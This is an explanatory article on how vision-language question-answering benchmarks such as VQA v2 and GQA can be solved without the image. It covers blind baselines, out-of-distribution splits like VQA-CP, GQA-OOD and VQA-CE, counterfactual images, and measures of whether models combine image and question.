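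CIDEr also has practical advantages. It only counts words, so it costs almost nothing to run, and the same captions always get the same score against the same references. Yang and colleagues point out that a score from a model acting as judge can change with the prompt or when the provider updates the model. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to using such judges, though. The automated version of Cheng and colleagues' test, which uses GPT-4o to compare captions of 600 photographs, costs about $4 per model.

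## How much can a model score without seeing the image?

It is often easy to answer a question about a photograph without seeing it, though hard to describe the photograph. For example, "What color is the toilet?" has an obvious best guess. To measure how much a model can score by guessing, researchers test a blind model, which gets the question but not the image. VQA v2 and GQA were each published with a blind baseline.

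### The original blind baselines

Goyal and colleagues' blind model had much the same design as d-LSTM+n-I, one of the three models they tested on the new data, but without the image input. It read the question with an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sentence word by word, and learned from the training data which answers usually go with which questions. The scores below are VQA accuracy on the official VQA v2 test.

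| Model | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 25.98% | 61.20% | 0.36% | 1.17% |
| Question only | 44.26% | 67.01% | 31.55% | 27.37% |
| d-LSTM+n-I (similar design, with images) | 54.22% | 73.46% | 35.18% | 41.83% |
| MCB (best model with images) | 62.27% | 78.82% | 38.28% | 53.36% |

The blind model's score was 71% of MCB's. Part of MCB's lead comes from its better design, so d-LSTM+n-I is the fairer comparison. That model, which sees the images, scored ten points higher than the blind model.

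Judging from the overall scores and the scores by type, about 41% of the test questions are yes/no, 11% need a number and 48% need some other answer. The blind model therefore earned about 28 of its 44 points on yes/no questions, where always answering "yes" does nearly as well. The images helped most with the "other" questions, which account for about 12 of the 18 points by which MCB beat the blind model.

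On number questions, the images added less than seven points even for MCB. This is more likely because models in 2017 were bad at counting than because the questions were easy to guess, since the blind model got less than a third of the points on them.

Goyal and colleagues also trained a blind model on the original dataset and tested it on the balanced validation questions, where it scored 41.40%. Retraining it on a balanced set of the same size raised its score only to 41.47%, while MCB, which uses the images, gained almost two points from the same change.

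For GQA, Hudson and Manning also trained an LSTM on the questions alone. It scored 41.07%, although the abstract of their paper gives 42.1%. The table compares the LSTM with always giving the most common answer for the question's group, with a simple network that combined the LSTM with image features, and with MAC.

| Question type | Most common answer | Question only | Simple network with images | MAC |
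|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 16.99% | 22.69% | 31.80% | 38.91% |
| Choose | 26.58% | 57.15% | 61.40% | 70.59% |
| Verify | 58.80% | 65.78% | 67.00% | 75.45% |
| Logical | 50.11% | 61.73% | 62.05% | 69.99% |
| Compare | 41.91% | 57.79% | 56.62% | 60.04% |
| All | 31.31% | 41.07% | 46.55% | 54.06% |

The blind model reached 76% of MAC's score. On comparison questions, it did slightly better than the simple network that saw the images, and it also beat the winner of the 2017 VQA competition, which scored 56.32%.

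Much of the blind model's score comes from the question format. Judging by the figures, about 47% of the test questions are yes/no questions or offer a choice of answers. Tossing a coin on those would earn about 23 points, more than half of the blind model's score. The model got fewer than one in four of the open query questions right.

Some of the score comes from clues in the wording. On questions about whether an object is present, choosing the most common answer in each group was right 54% of the time, but the blind model scored 74%. The clue may be the kind of object that GQA's program tends to choose as a decoy.

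### The highest possible blind score on VQA v2

Complementary pairs limit how much a model can score by guessing. If workers had found a valid pair for every question, a blind model could have answered at most 50% correctly, because it would get at least one answer in each pair wrong.

But 22% of the original questions have no second photograph, and about 9% of the rest have a second photograph with the same answer. The table shows what this means for every 100 original questions, if a model gets credit only for the most common answer.

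| Original questions | Questions in VQA v2 | Most a blind model can get right |
|---|---|---|
| 71 with a working pair | 142 | 71 |
| 7 with a second photograph but the same answer | 14 | 14 |
| 22 with a single photograph | 22 | 22 |
| 100 in total | 178 | 107 (60%) |

The failed pairs therefore raise the limit by about ten points. The limit is nearly the same, 61%, if the 9% is a share of all the original questions.

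A real blind model would score below this, because matching it would require knowing the best answer to every question in advance. People also ask the same question about many photographs, so a blind model has to give the same answer to every "What color is the toilet?" in the test, not just to the two in a pair.

Partial credit works in the other direction, because a blind answer can earn points on both halves of a pair. If s is the average credit it earns on the half it gets wrong, the limit becomes:

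highest blind score = (107 + 71s) / 178

If one person in ten gave the "wrong" answer for the second photograph in every pair, s would be 0.3 and the limit would rise from 60% to 72%. If two did, it would rise to 84%.

A blind model can sometimes score even higher by choosing an answer that is not the most common one for either photograph. Suppose that for one couch six people answer "white", three answer "off-white" and one answers "tan". For the other couch, six answer "tan", three answer "off-white" and one answers "white". A model that answers "white" both times earns 100% and 30%, or 1.3 points in total. A model that answers "off-white" both times earns 90% on each, or 1.8 points.

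Disagreement among annotators can also lower the limit. If only two or three people give the most common answer, no answer earns full marks. The exact limit under the official scoring depends on how the annotators' answers overlap within each pair. The blind score of 44.26% is therefore probably further from the true limit than from 60%.

### Counting every question that some model can guess

*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* gives a much higher figure for VQA v2. The DatologyAI team gave its 27 models the questions from each dataset without the images, and reports that over 70% of VQA v2 samples "can be answered correctly using language priors alone".

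They also report a more precise figure, 72.07%, for a pool that includes MMBench and MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam-style questions. VQA v2 supplies 214,354 of the pool's 220,413 questions. The share for VQA v2 alone is between 71.3% and 74.1%, depending on how many of the other 6,059 questions the blind models solved.

This is the share of questions that at least one of the 27 models, or perhaps at least two, answered correctly, not the score of any single model. The team set a threshold for each dataset, and for VQA v2 it was 1. According to the main text, one correct model was enough to count a question as solvable without the image, but according to a figure caption, the number of correct models had to exceed the threshold, which would mean at least two.

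With this many models, luck matters a great deal. If M models guess at random among N possible answers, the chance that at least one of them is right is:

1 − (1 − 1/N)^M

The DatologyAI team gives this formula in its criticism of multiple-choice tests. For a yes/no question and 27 models, the result is more than 99.9999%. Real models do not guess independently, and many probably tend to give the same answer, but one or two that disagree with the rest are enough.

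The team set the threshold at 6 for MMBench and MMMU-Pro to allow for luck, since about a quarter of 27 random guessers would pick the right one of four options. The same reasoning would give a threshold of 13 for yes/no questions, but the team kept a threshold of 1 for VQA v2, where about 41% of questions are yes/no.

Complementary pairs don't stop this way of counting from overstating how many questions can be solved blind. If every question in a yes/no set is paired with a second image that reverses the answer, any single blind model gets exactly half of the questions right. But if one blind model always answers "yes" and another always answers "no", one of them gets each question right, so 100% of the questions count as solvable blind.

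Yes/no questions can't account for the whole 71%. Even if the 27 models covered all of them, they must also have covered at least half of the remaining questions, assuming that the validation questions have the same mix of types as the test questions. The blind model from 2017 earned less than a third of the points on the remaining questions. But many models guessing also do better than one on open questions, because their guesses differ. Asked about the colour of a bus, some will guess "red" and others "yellow" or "white", and one of them will usually be right.

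The team do not specify how they scored the VQA v2 answers. If they accepted a match with any of the ten annotators' answers, that would also have raised the figure.

Their results on counting show that the two measures can differ widely. They classed 41.6% of the counting questions as solvable blind, even with thresholds of four and six models, but removing the images lowered the average counting score by 60.2 points. Most models scored between 63% and 80% on the original counting questions, so their average blind accuracy was probably 20% or less.

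### Comparing the count with chance

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compared a count of this kind with random guessing. They gave 4,751 questions from ten datasets, without the images, to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The datasets cover medical images, documents, videos and text in photographs, and do not include VQA v2 or GQA. For 46% of the questions, at least one model was right.

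| Type of question | Number of questions | At least one of five models right | Expected if all five guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 536 | 86.2% | 96.9% |
| Multiple choice | 2,280 | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Other open questions | 1,935 | 17.5% | – |

On yes/no and multiple-choice questions, the five models together did worse than five random guessers would have, partly because they did not always guess. GPT-5.5, for example, returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the counts for these two types of question are weak evidence of how well the questions can be answered from the text alone.

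The 17.5% on open questions is more informative, because lucky guesses contribute much less to it. It probably understates how well a model would score on VQA v2 without the image. Many of the open questions behind the 17.5% ask about the contents of a particular document, which are much harder to guess than the colour of a toilet.

Even three models together can push the count far above what any one of them achieves. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested three strong commercial models without images on three sets of multiple-choice questions, one from exams and two on medicine and biology.

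| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | At least one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 49.6% | 44.6% | 75.3% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 49.2% | 37.9% | 74.3% |
| MicroVQA | 43.8% | 44.9% | 32.1% | 77.0% |

No model answered half of the questions correctly on any of the three benchmarks, but together the models answered about three quarters correctly. A combined score of 70% for 27 models can therefore occur even if each model scores much lower without seeing the image.

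### How current models do one at a time

Recent studies that withhold the images tend to use other datasets or mix a few GQA questions with many others. Their results vary widely, partly because they use different questions and ways of asking them.

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to GQA. It tested six open models with up to 11 billion parameters on 540 images and their original questions, drawn from 21 benchmarks including GQA. The models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the images and 5% to 9% without them.

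That is far below the 41% that Hudson and Manning's simple LSTM scored on GQA. The mix of questions explains part of the gap, because 192 of the 540 images test reading text or interpreting charts and diagrams, where guessing rarely works. The LSTM had also learned from GQA's training questions which answers were common, and the newer models had not.

The newer models may also have declined to answer, which scores no points. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, models pointed out that the image was missing for 49% of the questions about text in photographs and 43% of those about documents, but almost never for the multiple-choice questions about microscopy.

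At the other extreme, Asadi and colleagues found that four leading commercial models kept, on average, 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when they received no images. The benchmarks were the three in the table above, a set of radiology questions and two sets of video questions.

These percentages are a model's blind accuracy divided by its accuracy with images, with no correction for guessing. On a yes/no test where a model scores 70% with images, random guessing would score about 50%, which is 71% of the model's accuracy. The radiology benchmark consisted entirely of yes/no questions, and almost all the questions in the other five were multiple choice.

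GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly without images, about twice the score expected from random guessing if every question had four options.

When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks than when they simply asked the question. They suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it had an image, but not when it has been told to guess. Whatever the reason, a single blind score may understate how well a model can do from the text alone.

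Kang and colleagues got a result between these extremes. Their 20 models answered 49% to 60% of the 960 questions correctly without the images, and 57% to 94% with them. In the test without images, most models received only the question and its answer options, and those that can't run without an image received a plain grey one. The options again make it easier to guess correctly.

Training a blind model on a benchmark's questions can greatly raise its score. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the images removed. On test questions held out from training, it beat all the leading commercial models, which were given the X-rays, and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average.

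The ReXVQA experiment shows that a model without special training may miss clues that a trained one would find, although ReXVQA uses chest X-rays rather than everyday photographs and does not pair its questions as VQA v2 does. The blind baselines for VQA v2 and GQA had such training but used much weaker language models, so a modern language model trained on VQA v2's questions would probably score above 44%.

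Blind scores could also be higher if a model saw the answers in training. The DatologyAI team used VQA v2's validation questions, whose answers have been public for years, so a model could have memorized them.

### Does a correct blind guess mean that a model ignores images?

Blind tests measure how much a question reveals about its answer. They don't show whether a model uses the image when it has one. A person who guesses that an unseen toilet is white will still look at it if they can, and a model may do the same. Asadi and colleagues write that they do not claim that models never use images.

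The gap between a model's two scores also gives only a minimum for how often the image helped. If a model answers 44 of 100 questions correctly without images and 62 with them, the images corrected at least 18 answers. They may have corrected 32 and made 14 correct guesses wrong. When the model is right both times, the scores do not show whether it used the image. To find out, researchers have to change the image, for example by shuffling the images among the questions.

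Ahmed and colleagues explain why there is still reason for suspicion. They measure how much an image adds to a question as:

information from the image = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V)

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the image is also given. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a model that ignores images can reach a training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) that exceeds the best possible loss by exactly the difference between the two terms.

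For a yes/no question, the image can add at most 0.14 bits of information about the answer if the answer is "yes" 98% of the time, but up to a full bit if the two answers are equally common. Training on questions that are easy to guess therefore does little to teach a model to use the image, though it may have learned to do so from other training data.

There is also direct evidence that VLMs use the images. The DatologyAI team removed the questions that their blind models had solved, along with a few faulty ones, then tested models on the rest with the images included. On the pool made up mostly of VQA v2 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scored 78.9% before the filtering and 59.8% after. InternVL2-2B, a much smaller model, scored 63.5% and 41.7%. The models still answered a large share of the questions that almost none of them could answer without the image, so they must have got much of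 the information from it.

Removing every question that a blind model can solve creates new problems, however. Suppose a complementary pair shows a white toilet and a blue one. Blind models will guess "white", so the filter drops the first photograph and keeps the second. If this happens to every such pair, the remaining questions about toilets all have unusual answers, which favors a model that has learned to avoid the obvious answer. The filter also breaks up the pairs, so nobody can check whether a model tells the two photographs apart. Hudson and Manning avoided the bias toward unusual answers in GQA by keeping common answers more frequent than rare ones.

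Kang and colleagues used a gentler method. They kept all 960 questions for the main comparison, then repeated the analysis for each model on only the questions it had missed without the image (between 317 and 498 per model). This way, one model's lucky guess doesn't remove a question for the others. But each model is then scored on a different set of questions, so these scores are not directly comparable.

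## Do models lean on common answers even when they see the image?

A model that receives the photograph can still default to answers that were common in training. An ordinary test split does not reveal this, because the same answers are common in the test.

Researchers can detect reliance on common answers by changing how often each answer occurs between training and test. Suppose 90 of 100 toilets in training are white and 10 are blue, while the test has 10 white and 90 blue. A model that recognises colours keeps its score, but one that always answers "white" drops from 90% accuracy to 10%. This is usually called out-of-distribution testing.

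### VQA-CP

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, rearranged existing questions to build VQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors". There is one version for each VQA dataset. They pooled the training and validation questions, since the test answers are private, and divided them again:

1. Group the questions that share both their opening words and their correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go together if both answers are "white". If the dog is black, its question goes into another group.
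2. Put one group in the test split. Then put in the training split whichever group covers the most test words that training still lacks.
3. Repeat until the test split has about a third of the data, and put the rest in training.

Questions with the same opening and the same correct answer form a group, and each group goes into either training or the test. If the "Is there a" questions with the answer "yes" go into the test, a model never sees one in training. In the VQA v2 version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test. Training includes 99% of the words in the test questions, so unfamiliar words are not the difficulty.

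The training split uses about 121,000 of the 123,287 available photographs and the test split uses about 98,000, so nearly every test photograph also appears in training with other questions.

| Model | Trained and tested on VQA v2 | Trained and tested on VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the opening words | 32.06% | 8.76% |
| Question only | 43.01% | 15.95% |
| d-LSTM+n-I | 51.61% | 19.73% |
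| NMN | 51.62% | 27.47% |
| SAN | 52.02% | 24.96% |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% |

Every model lost at least 23 points. MCB's score on yes/no questions fell from 78% to 41%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so MCB must often have given the answer that was common in training. On questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor numbers, it lost only 11 points.

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues also adapted an existing model, SAN, into GVQA, which has separate parts for recognising what is in the picture and for working out what kind of answer the question needs. GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, six points more than SAN, but it scored four points less than SAN on ordinary VQA v2.

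### Is a reversed test fair?

Hudson and Manning objected that such splits penalise sensible guesses, but a model tested on VQA-CP does not have to guess, because it has the photograph. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues argued that a model answering for the right reasons should recognise black at test time even if "white" was the most popular answer in training. They still suggested that future models could use prior knowledge when they were unsure what an image showed.

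The objection is stronger for yes/no questions. For questions with a given opening, VQA-CP can remove every "yes" example from training instead of just making "yes" rare. A model that then answers "no" to those questions has learned a rule that holds for every training example with that opening.

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, pointed out that the common answers in training are roughly the rare ones in the test, so a method can score well by reversing the answer frequencies it learned. They demonstrated this with a program that doesn't use the images. It counts the training answers for each question opening, then guesses at random with the odds inverted. If the training answers for an opening were 900 "no" and 100 "yes", it guesses "yes" nine times out of ten.

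They also tested three versions of UpDown, a model that attends to objects found by a detector. The first was the standard model. The second gave its second-ranked answer instead of its top one. The third was trained on extra copies of the questions paired with the wrong photographs, and was penalised for giving the correct answer to them. The last column shows scores on 8,000 questions held out from the training split, where the common answers are not reversed.

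| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All VQA-CP test questions | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 42.98% | 12.18% | 43.95% | 38.82% | 64.73% |
| Inverted random guessing | 83.25% | 49.30% | 0.02% | 31.81% | 24.35% |
| UpDown, second choice only | 82.44% | 27.63% | 22.26% | 40.61% | 30.90% |
| UpDown, trained with wrong photographs | 83.89% | 41.60% | 44.20% | 55.37% | 54.24% |
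| Best earlier method | 72.58% | 31.12% | 46.97% | 52.01% | – |

Inverted guessing beat every published method on yes/no and number questions. Training on questions paired with the wrong photographs gave the best overall score, but almost all the gain came from those two question types, and the model's score fell ten points on the held-out questions.

Researchers usually missed this loss because they checked ordinary performance by retraining their method on VQA v2, where the complementary pairs leave less imbalance to reverse. The wrong-photograph method lost less than three points when retrained this way. VQA-CP also has no validation split, so many groups chose their settings using the test questions.

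Teney and colleagues still considered VQA-CP useful. They recommended testing the same trained model on both the reversed questions and the held-out ones, and focusing on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, because these are hard to answer by reversal.

### GQA-OOD

*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) keeps GQA's training questions unchanged, including their natural regularities, and scores models separately on common and rare answers. It also provides a validation split, so developers have no reason to tune on the test set.

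An answer can be common for one subject and rare for another, as red is for roses and violets. Kervadec and colleagues therefore judged rarity within GQA's local groups, such as the questions about what a table is made of. They kept only groups with uneven answers, where entropy was below 90% of the maximum. They counted an answer as rare if it occurred at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group.

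The balanced group of 400 table questions in the earlier example has 87% of the maximum entropy, so it would stay in. Its four answers occur 100 times on average, which puts the limit at 120. That makes "wood" (200 answers) common and "glass" (100), "metal" (60) and "plastic" (40) rare.

The main test set has 2,796 questions, of which 1,733 have common answers and 1,063 have rare ones.

| Model | All of GQA test-dev | Common answers | Rare answers |
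|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 39.1% | 34.8% | 24.0% |
| UpDown | 51.6% | 49.1% | 42.1% |
| MCAN | 56.3% | 53.4% | 46.5% |
| MMN | 59.6% | 55.5% | 48.0% |
| LXMERT | 59.6% | 57.7% | 49.8% |

All the models did worse on rare answers, but those given images lost seven or eight points, far less than the losses on VQA-CP. To check that the rare-answer score detects reliance on common answers, Kervadec and colleagues trained one version of UpDown on GQA's balanced questions and another on the unbalanced ones. On a standard validation set, the balanced version scored 60.7% and the unbalanced version 59.8%. The gap was wider on rare answers, at 45.4% against 41.9%, and wider still under the strictest definition of "rare", at 24.6% against 18.3%.

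Poor recognition seems to explain much of models' reliance on common answers. Kervadec and colleagues also trained a model that received GQA's annotated list of the objects in each picture instead of the photograph. Its accuracy was almost the same for rare and common answers. LXMERT, which worked from the photograph, gave a common answer to about a quarter of the questions whose correct answer was rare. This partly supports Hudson and Manning's view, since models guessed most when they could not recognize what was in the picture.

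The results also support the criticism of VQA-CP. A method called LM, designed to stop models from relying on the question alone, raised UpDown's VQA-CP score from 40.1% to 52.0% but lowered its accuracy on GQA-OOD's rare answers from 42.1% to 32.2%. Two similar methods also lowered UpDown's accuracy on rare answers.

### VQA-CE

A shortcut can depend on the image as well as the question. In VQA v2, if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, the answer is "tennis" 98% of the time. The rule fails for "What sport field is in the background?", where the answer is "soccer" although someone is holding a racket. A blind test, which withholds the image, cannot detect this kind of shortcut.

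Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched automatically for rules that predict an answer from words in the question and objects in the photograph. They reduced each training example to a list of its question words, the objects a detector found, and the answer. A program then looked for combinations of words, objects or both that occurred at least about eight times and predicted one answer correctly at least 30% of the time. It found about 1.12 million rules, roughly 90% of which combined words with objects.

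They then applied the rules to VQA v2's validation questions. At least one matching rule gave the right answer for 147,681 questions. Every matching rule was wrong for another 63,298, and these counterexamples make up VQA-CE. Researchers can test any model trained on VQA v2 on these questions without retraining it.

| Model | All validation questions | Some rule is right | Every rule is wrong (VQA-CE) |
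|---|---|---|---|
| The rules combined | 42.26% | 61.13% | 0.00% |
| Question only | 44.12% | 58.61% | 11.59% |
| UpDown | 63.52% | 76.69% | 33.91% |
| BLOCK | 63.89% | 77.65% | 32.91% |
| ViLBERT | 67.77% | 80.50% | 39.24% |

BLOCK is slightly ahead of UpDown overall, but only because it does better where a rule works.

Some of the rules predicted the models' mistakes exactly. One rule gives the answer "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the picture contains a skateboard. It applied to 31 validation questions and was wrong on four. UpDown and ViLBERT answered "skateboarding" to all 31, including the four where the rule was wrong. The model that saw only the question never gave that answer, and mostly answered "baseball".

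Dancette and colleagues tested the UpDown model with seven methods that had worked on VQA-CP, and the largest gain on the counterexamples was half a point. That gain came from training with wrong photographs, which had added more than 15 points on VQA-CP.

The drop of about 30 points overstates the effect of shortcuts. The counterexamples contain fewer yes/no questions, which are easier for any method, and they are probably harder in other ways too. Without a human score on the same questions, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

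### Newer models on the same questions

Current VLMs learn from huge mixtures of data, and researchers often test them on these benchmarks without fine-tuning. Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, tested PaliGemma-3B, an open model, before and after fine-tuning one copy on VQA v2 and another on a tenth of GQA's training set.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
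|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 54.42% | 86.29% |
| VQA-CP | 54.29% | 86.21% |
| VQA-CE | 30.68% | 71.73% |
| GQA | 41.44% | 67.00% |
| GQA-OOD | 29.33% | 53.97% |

VQA-CP tests reliance on common answers only in models trained on its own training split, because the shift in answer frequencies is between that split and the test split. For any other model, the test split is another selection of VQA v2 questions. Some of those questions come from VQA v2's training set, so a model fine-tuned on that set has already seen their answers.

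After fine-tuning on VQA v2, PaliGemma scored 15 points lower on VQA-CE's counterexamples than on VQA v2 as a whole, about half of UpDown's drop. But PaliGemma missed fewer marks overall, and the share it missed doubled on the counterexamples, from 14% to 28%, while UpDown's rose by a factor of 1.8. Before fine-tuning, PaliGemma's drop was 24 points. Either the rules also hold in its other training data, or the counterexamples are simply harder.

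These scores may be too high. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all of PaliGemma's parameters on a tenth of VQA v2's training questions, and the model scored 95.80% on a sample of the validation questions. That is 15 points above the published human score, which suggests that some validation answers may have leaked into training. VQA-CE is made up of validation questions, so a leak would raise scores on it too.

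Fine-tuned PaliGemma scored 53.97% on GQA-OOD, close to LXMERT's 54.6%, with common and rare answers counted together. Huang and colleagues did not report the two separately, so their result does not show how much PaliGemma relies on common answers.

Besides withholding the images, Singla and colleagues tested whether models relied on the wording of the questions. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions from their 540 images alone, so that the original wording could not hint at the answers. All eleven models did worse on the new questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% to 35.9%, and the open model Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%. This is weak evidence of guessing, because the new questions were also harder. Claude rated their difficulty at 4.07 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for the originals, and human reviewers corrected 43% of Gemini's answers.

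### Pictures that contradict what models know

Other researchers make pictures in which the usual answer is wrong. The two studies below show that newer models also lean on common answers. Neither uses photographs or questions from VQA v2, COCO Captions or GQA, so they are not direct evidence about scores on those tests.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on edited pictures of familiar things, such as a bird with a third leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, using neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unedited subjects correctly. On the edited images, the models averaged 17.05% accuracy, and about three quarters of their answers were the ones that would be right for the unedited subject. They counted the legs correctly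 for 1% of the three-legged birds and 2.5% of the five-legged mammals. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the surroundings partly prompted the familiar answers.

Models from 2026 do better but still lean on common answers. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They gave 16 models four answers to choose from.

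| | Normal picture | Altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | – | 64.6% |

The human scores come from the majority vote of 25 people who saw each picture for a few seconds, so a typical individual would score somewhat lower. The models ran with their reasoning mode off. The two commercial ones, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, already have successors.

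When a model was wrong about an altered picture, it gave the usual count 77% of the time. If the models could not count, their wrong answers would have varied more. Models were also much more likely to give the usual count when a part was missing than when there was an extra one.

Sonnet 5 had the best score on the normal pictures but was well behind Gemma-4-31B on the altered ones. On an ordinary photograph, a model gets the same mark whether it counts a dog's legs or just knows that dogs have four. VQA v2 and GQA consist almost entirely of ordinary photographs, so models probably lose few points there by relying on common answers.

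Alzahrani and colleagues also tested what triggers the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the usual answer did not depend on the name. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some images were digitally altered. Turning on the reasoning mode in four of the open models added 3.8 points. Even with the warning, the 16 models averaged only 53.8%.

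## Do correct answers show that image and question were used together?

A correct answer can rest on the question alone, on the photograph alone, or on the two combined. "White" is a good guess for the colour of a toilet even without the photograph, and "tennis" is a good guess for a photograph of a tennis match even without the question. But to answer "What is the woman to the right of the boat holding?", a model needs the question to find the right woman and the photograph to see what is in her hand. Using the image and the text together to reach an answer that neither would give alone is called multimodal integration.

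Testing a blind model, which gets the question but not the image, shows only how well answers can be guessed from the question. Researchers have several other ways to check whether a model combined the image and the question. These methods suit VQA v2 and GQA better than COCO Captions, where the model gets no question and at most a standard instruction to describe the picture.

### Getting both photographs of a pair right

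VQA v2's complementary pairs are the simplest check, because a model that ignores the photographs cannot get both halves of a pair right. Goyal and colleagues counted how often HieCoAtt, one of the three models they tested, got both right.

| HieCoAtt's training data | Both answers right | Same answer for both | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5% | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| Balanced | 17.7% | 49.4% | 50.6% |

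After training on the original data, the model gave the same answer to both questions in six in ten pairs, although the correct answers nearly always differ. Balanced training reduced this to about half. But when the model gave two different answers, both were right only 34% of the time after the original training and 35% after balanced training. Balanced training therefore mostly made the model change its answer more often, with little effect on whether it changed to the right one.

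These pair scores are low even for a model that got about half of the questions right. If its results on the two photographs had been independent, it would have got both right about 25% of the time. The actual rate of 13.5% suggests that getting one photograph right often meant getting the other wrong, as happens when a model answers from the question alone. The comparison is rough, because VQA accuracy gives partial credit and includes questions that have no pair.

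Pair accuracy also has weaknesses. Random guessing gets both answers in a yes/no pair right a quarter of the time, so if 41% of the pairs are yes/no, guessing on those alone would give an overall score of about 10%. A model can also score low because it used both photographs but failed to recognise what was in them. Because only the photograph changes within a pair, a model could sometimes get both answers right without using the question. For example, it could answer "tennis" and "baseball" to "What sport is this?" from the pictures alone.

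Published pair scores for current VLMs are hard to find, although the VQA project's list of pairs makes them easy to calculate.

### Two photographs and two questions

*NaturalBench* (2024) solves this problem by varying the question as well. Each item has two photographs and two questions, and changing either the photograph or the question changes the answer. For example, one photograph might show a red bus and a blue car, and the other a blue bus and a red car. The questions could be "Is the bus red?" and "Is the car red?"

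*Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) describes three scores for such items. A model gets credit for question accuracy when it answers a question correctly for both photographs, for image accuracy when it answers both questions about a photograph correctly, and for group accuracy when it gets all four combinations right. The table shows what different strategies would score on the bus and car.

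| Strategy | Single answers right | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Question only ("yes" for the bus, "no" for the car) | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Photograph only ("yes" for one, "no" for the other) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6% |
| Using both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first four strategies have the same ordinary accuracy. Group accuracy is zero for any strategy that consistently ignores the image or the question, so high group accuracy across many items is strong evidence that a model uses the two together.

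NaturalBench starts from pairs of photographs whose captions leading models had failed to match. It adds questions, written by ChatGPT, whose answers differ between the two photographs. People answered more than 90% correctly, while the best models of 2024 did poorly. Because NaturalBench uses photographs that models had already confused, its results do not show how often models fail to combine image and question on ordinary snapshots like those in VQA v2.

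### Removing the interaction from a model's scores

In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) introduce EMAP, a method that changes the model's output instead of building new questions. It keeps what the question and the photograph each contribute separately and removes any effect that depends on their particular combination. If accuracy barely changes, the model gained little accuracy from the interaction between them.

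The method needs a model that gives a score to each possible answer. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on every question in a sample with every photograph, including combinations that do not belong together.
2. For each question, average the scores over all the photographs. This is the question's own contribution.
3. For each photograph, average the scores over all the questions.
4. For each original question and photograph, add the two averages and subtract the overall average. The answer with the highest new score becomes the model's answer.

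Suppose a model gives the following scores for "yes" on the bus and car, answering "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative.

| | Photo A (red bus, blue car) | Photo B (blue bus, red car) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the bus red? | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Is the car red? | −2 | +4 | +1 |
| Average | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1 |

All four answers are right. With the interaction removed, the score for the bus in photo A is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and for the bus in photo B it is 1 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.5. The scores for the car are also 0.5 and 1.5. The model now answers "yes" every time and is right half the time.

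No choice of numbers could avoid this. If every score is a question part plus a photograph part, the two scores that should be positive must have the same sum as the two that should be negative, which is impossible because the first sum would be positive and the second negative.

Hessel and Lee applied EMAP to LXMERT, a strong model of the time, which they fine-tuned on each dataset. They averaged the results over 15 random samples of 500 questions, and each sample required scoring 250,000 combinations of image and question.

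| | LXMERT | LXMERT without interactions | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | 70.3% | 40.5% | 23.4% |
| GQA | 60.3% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

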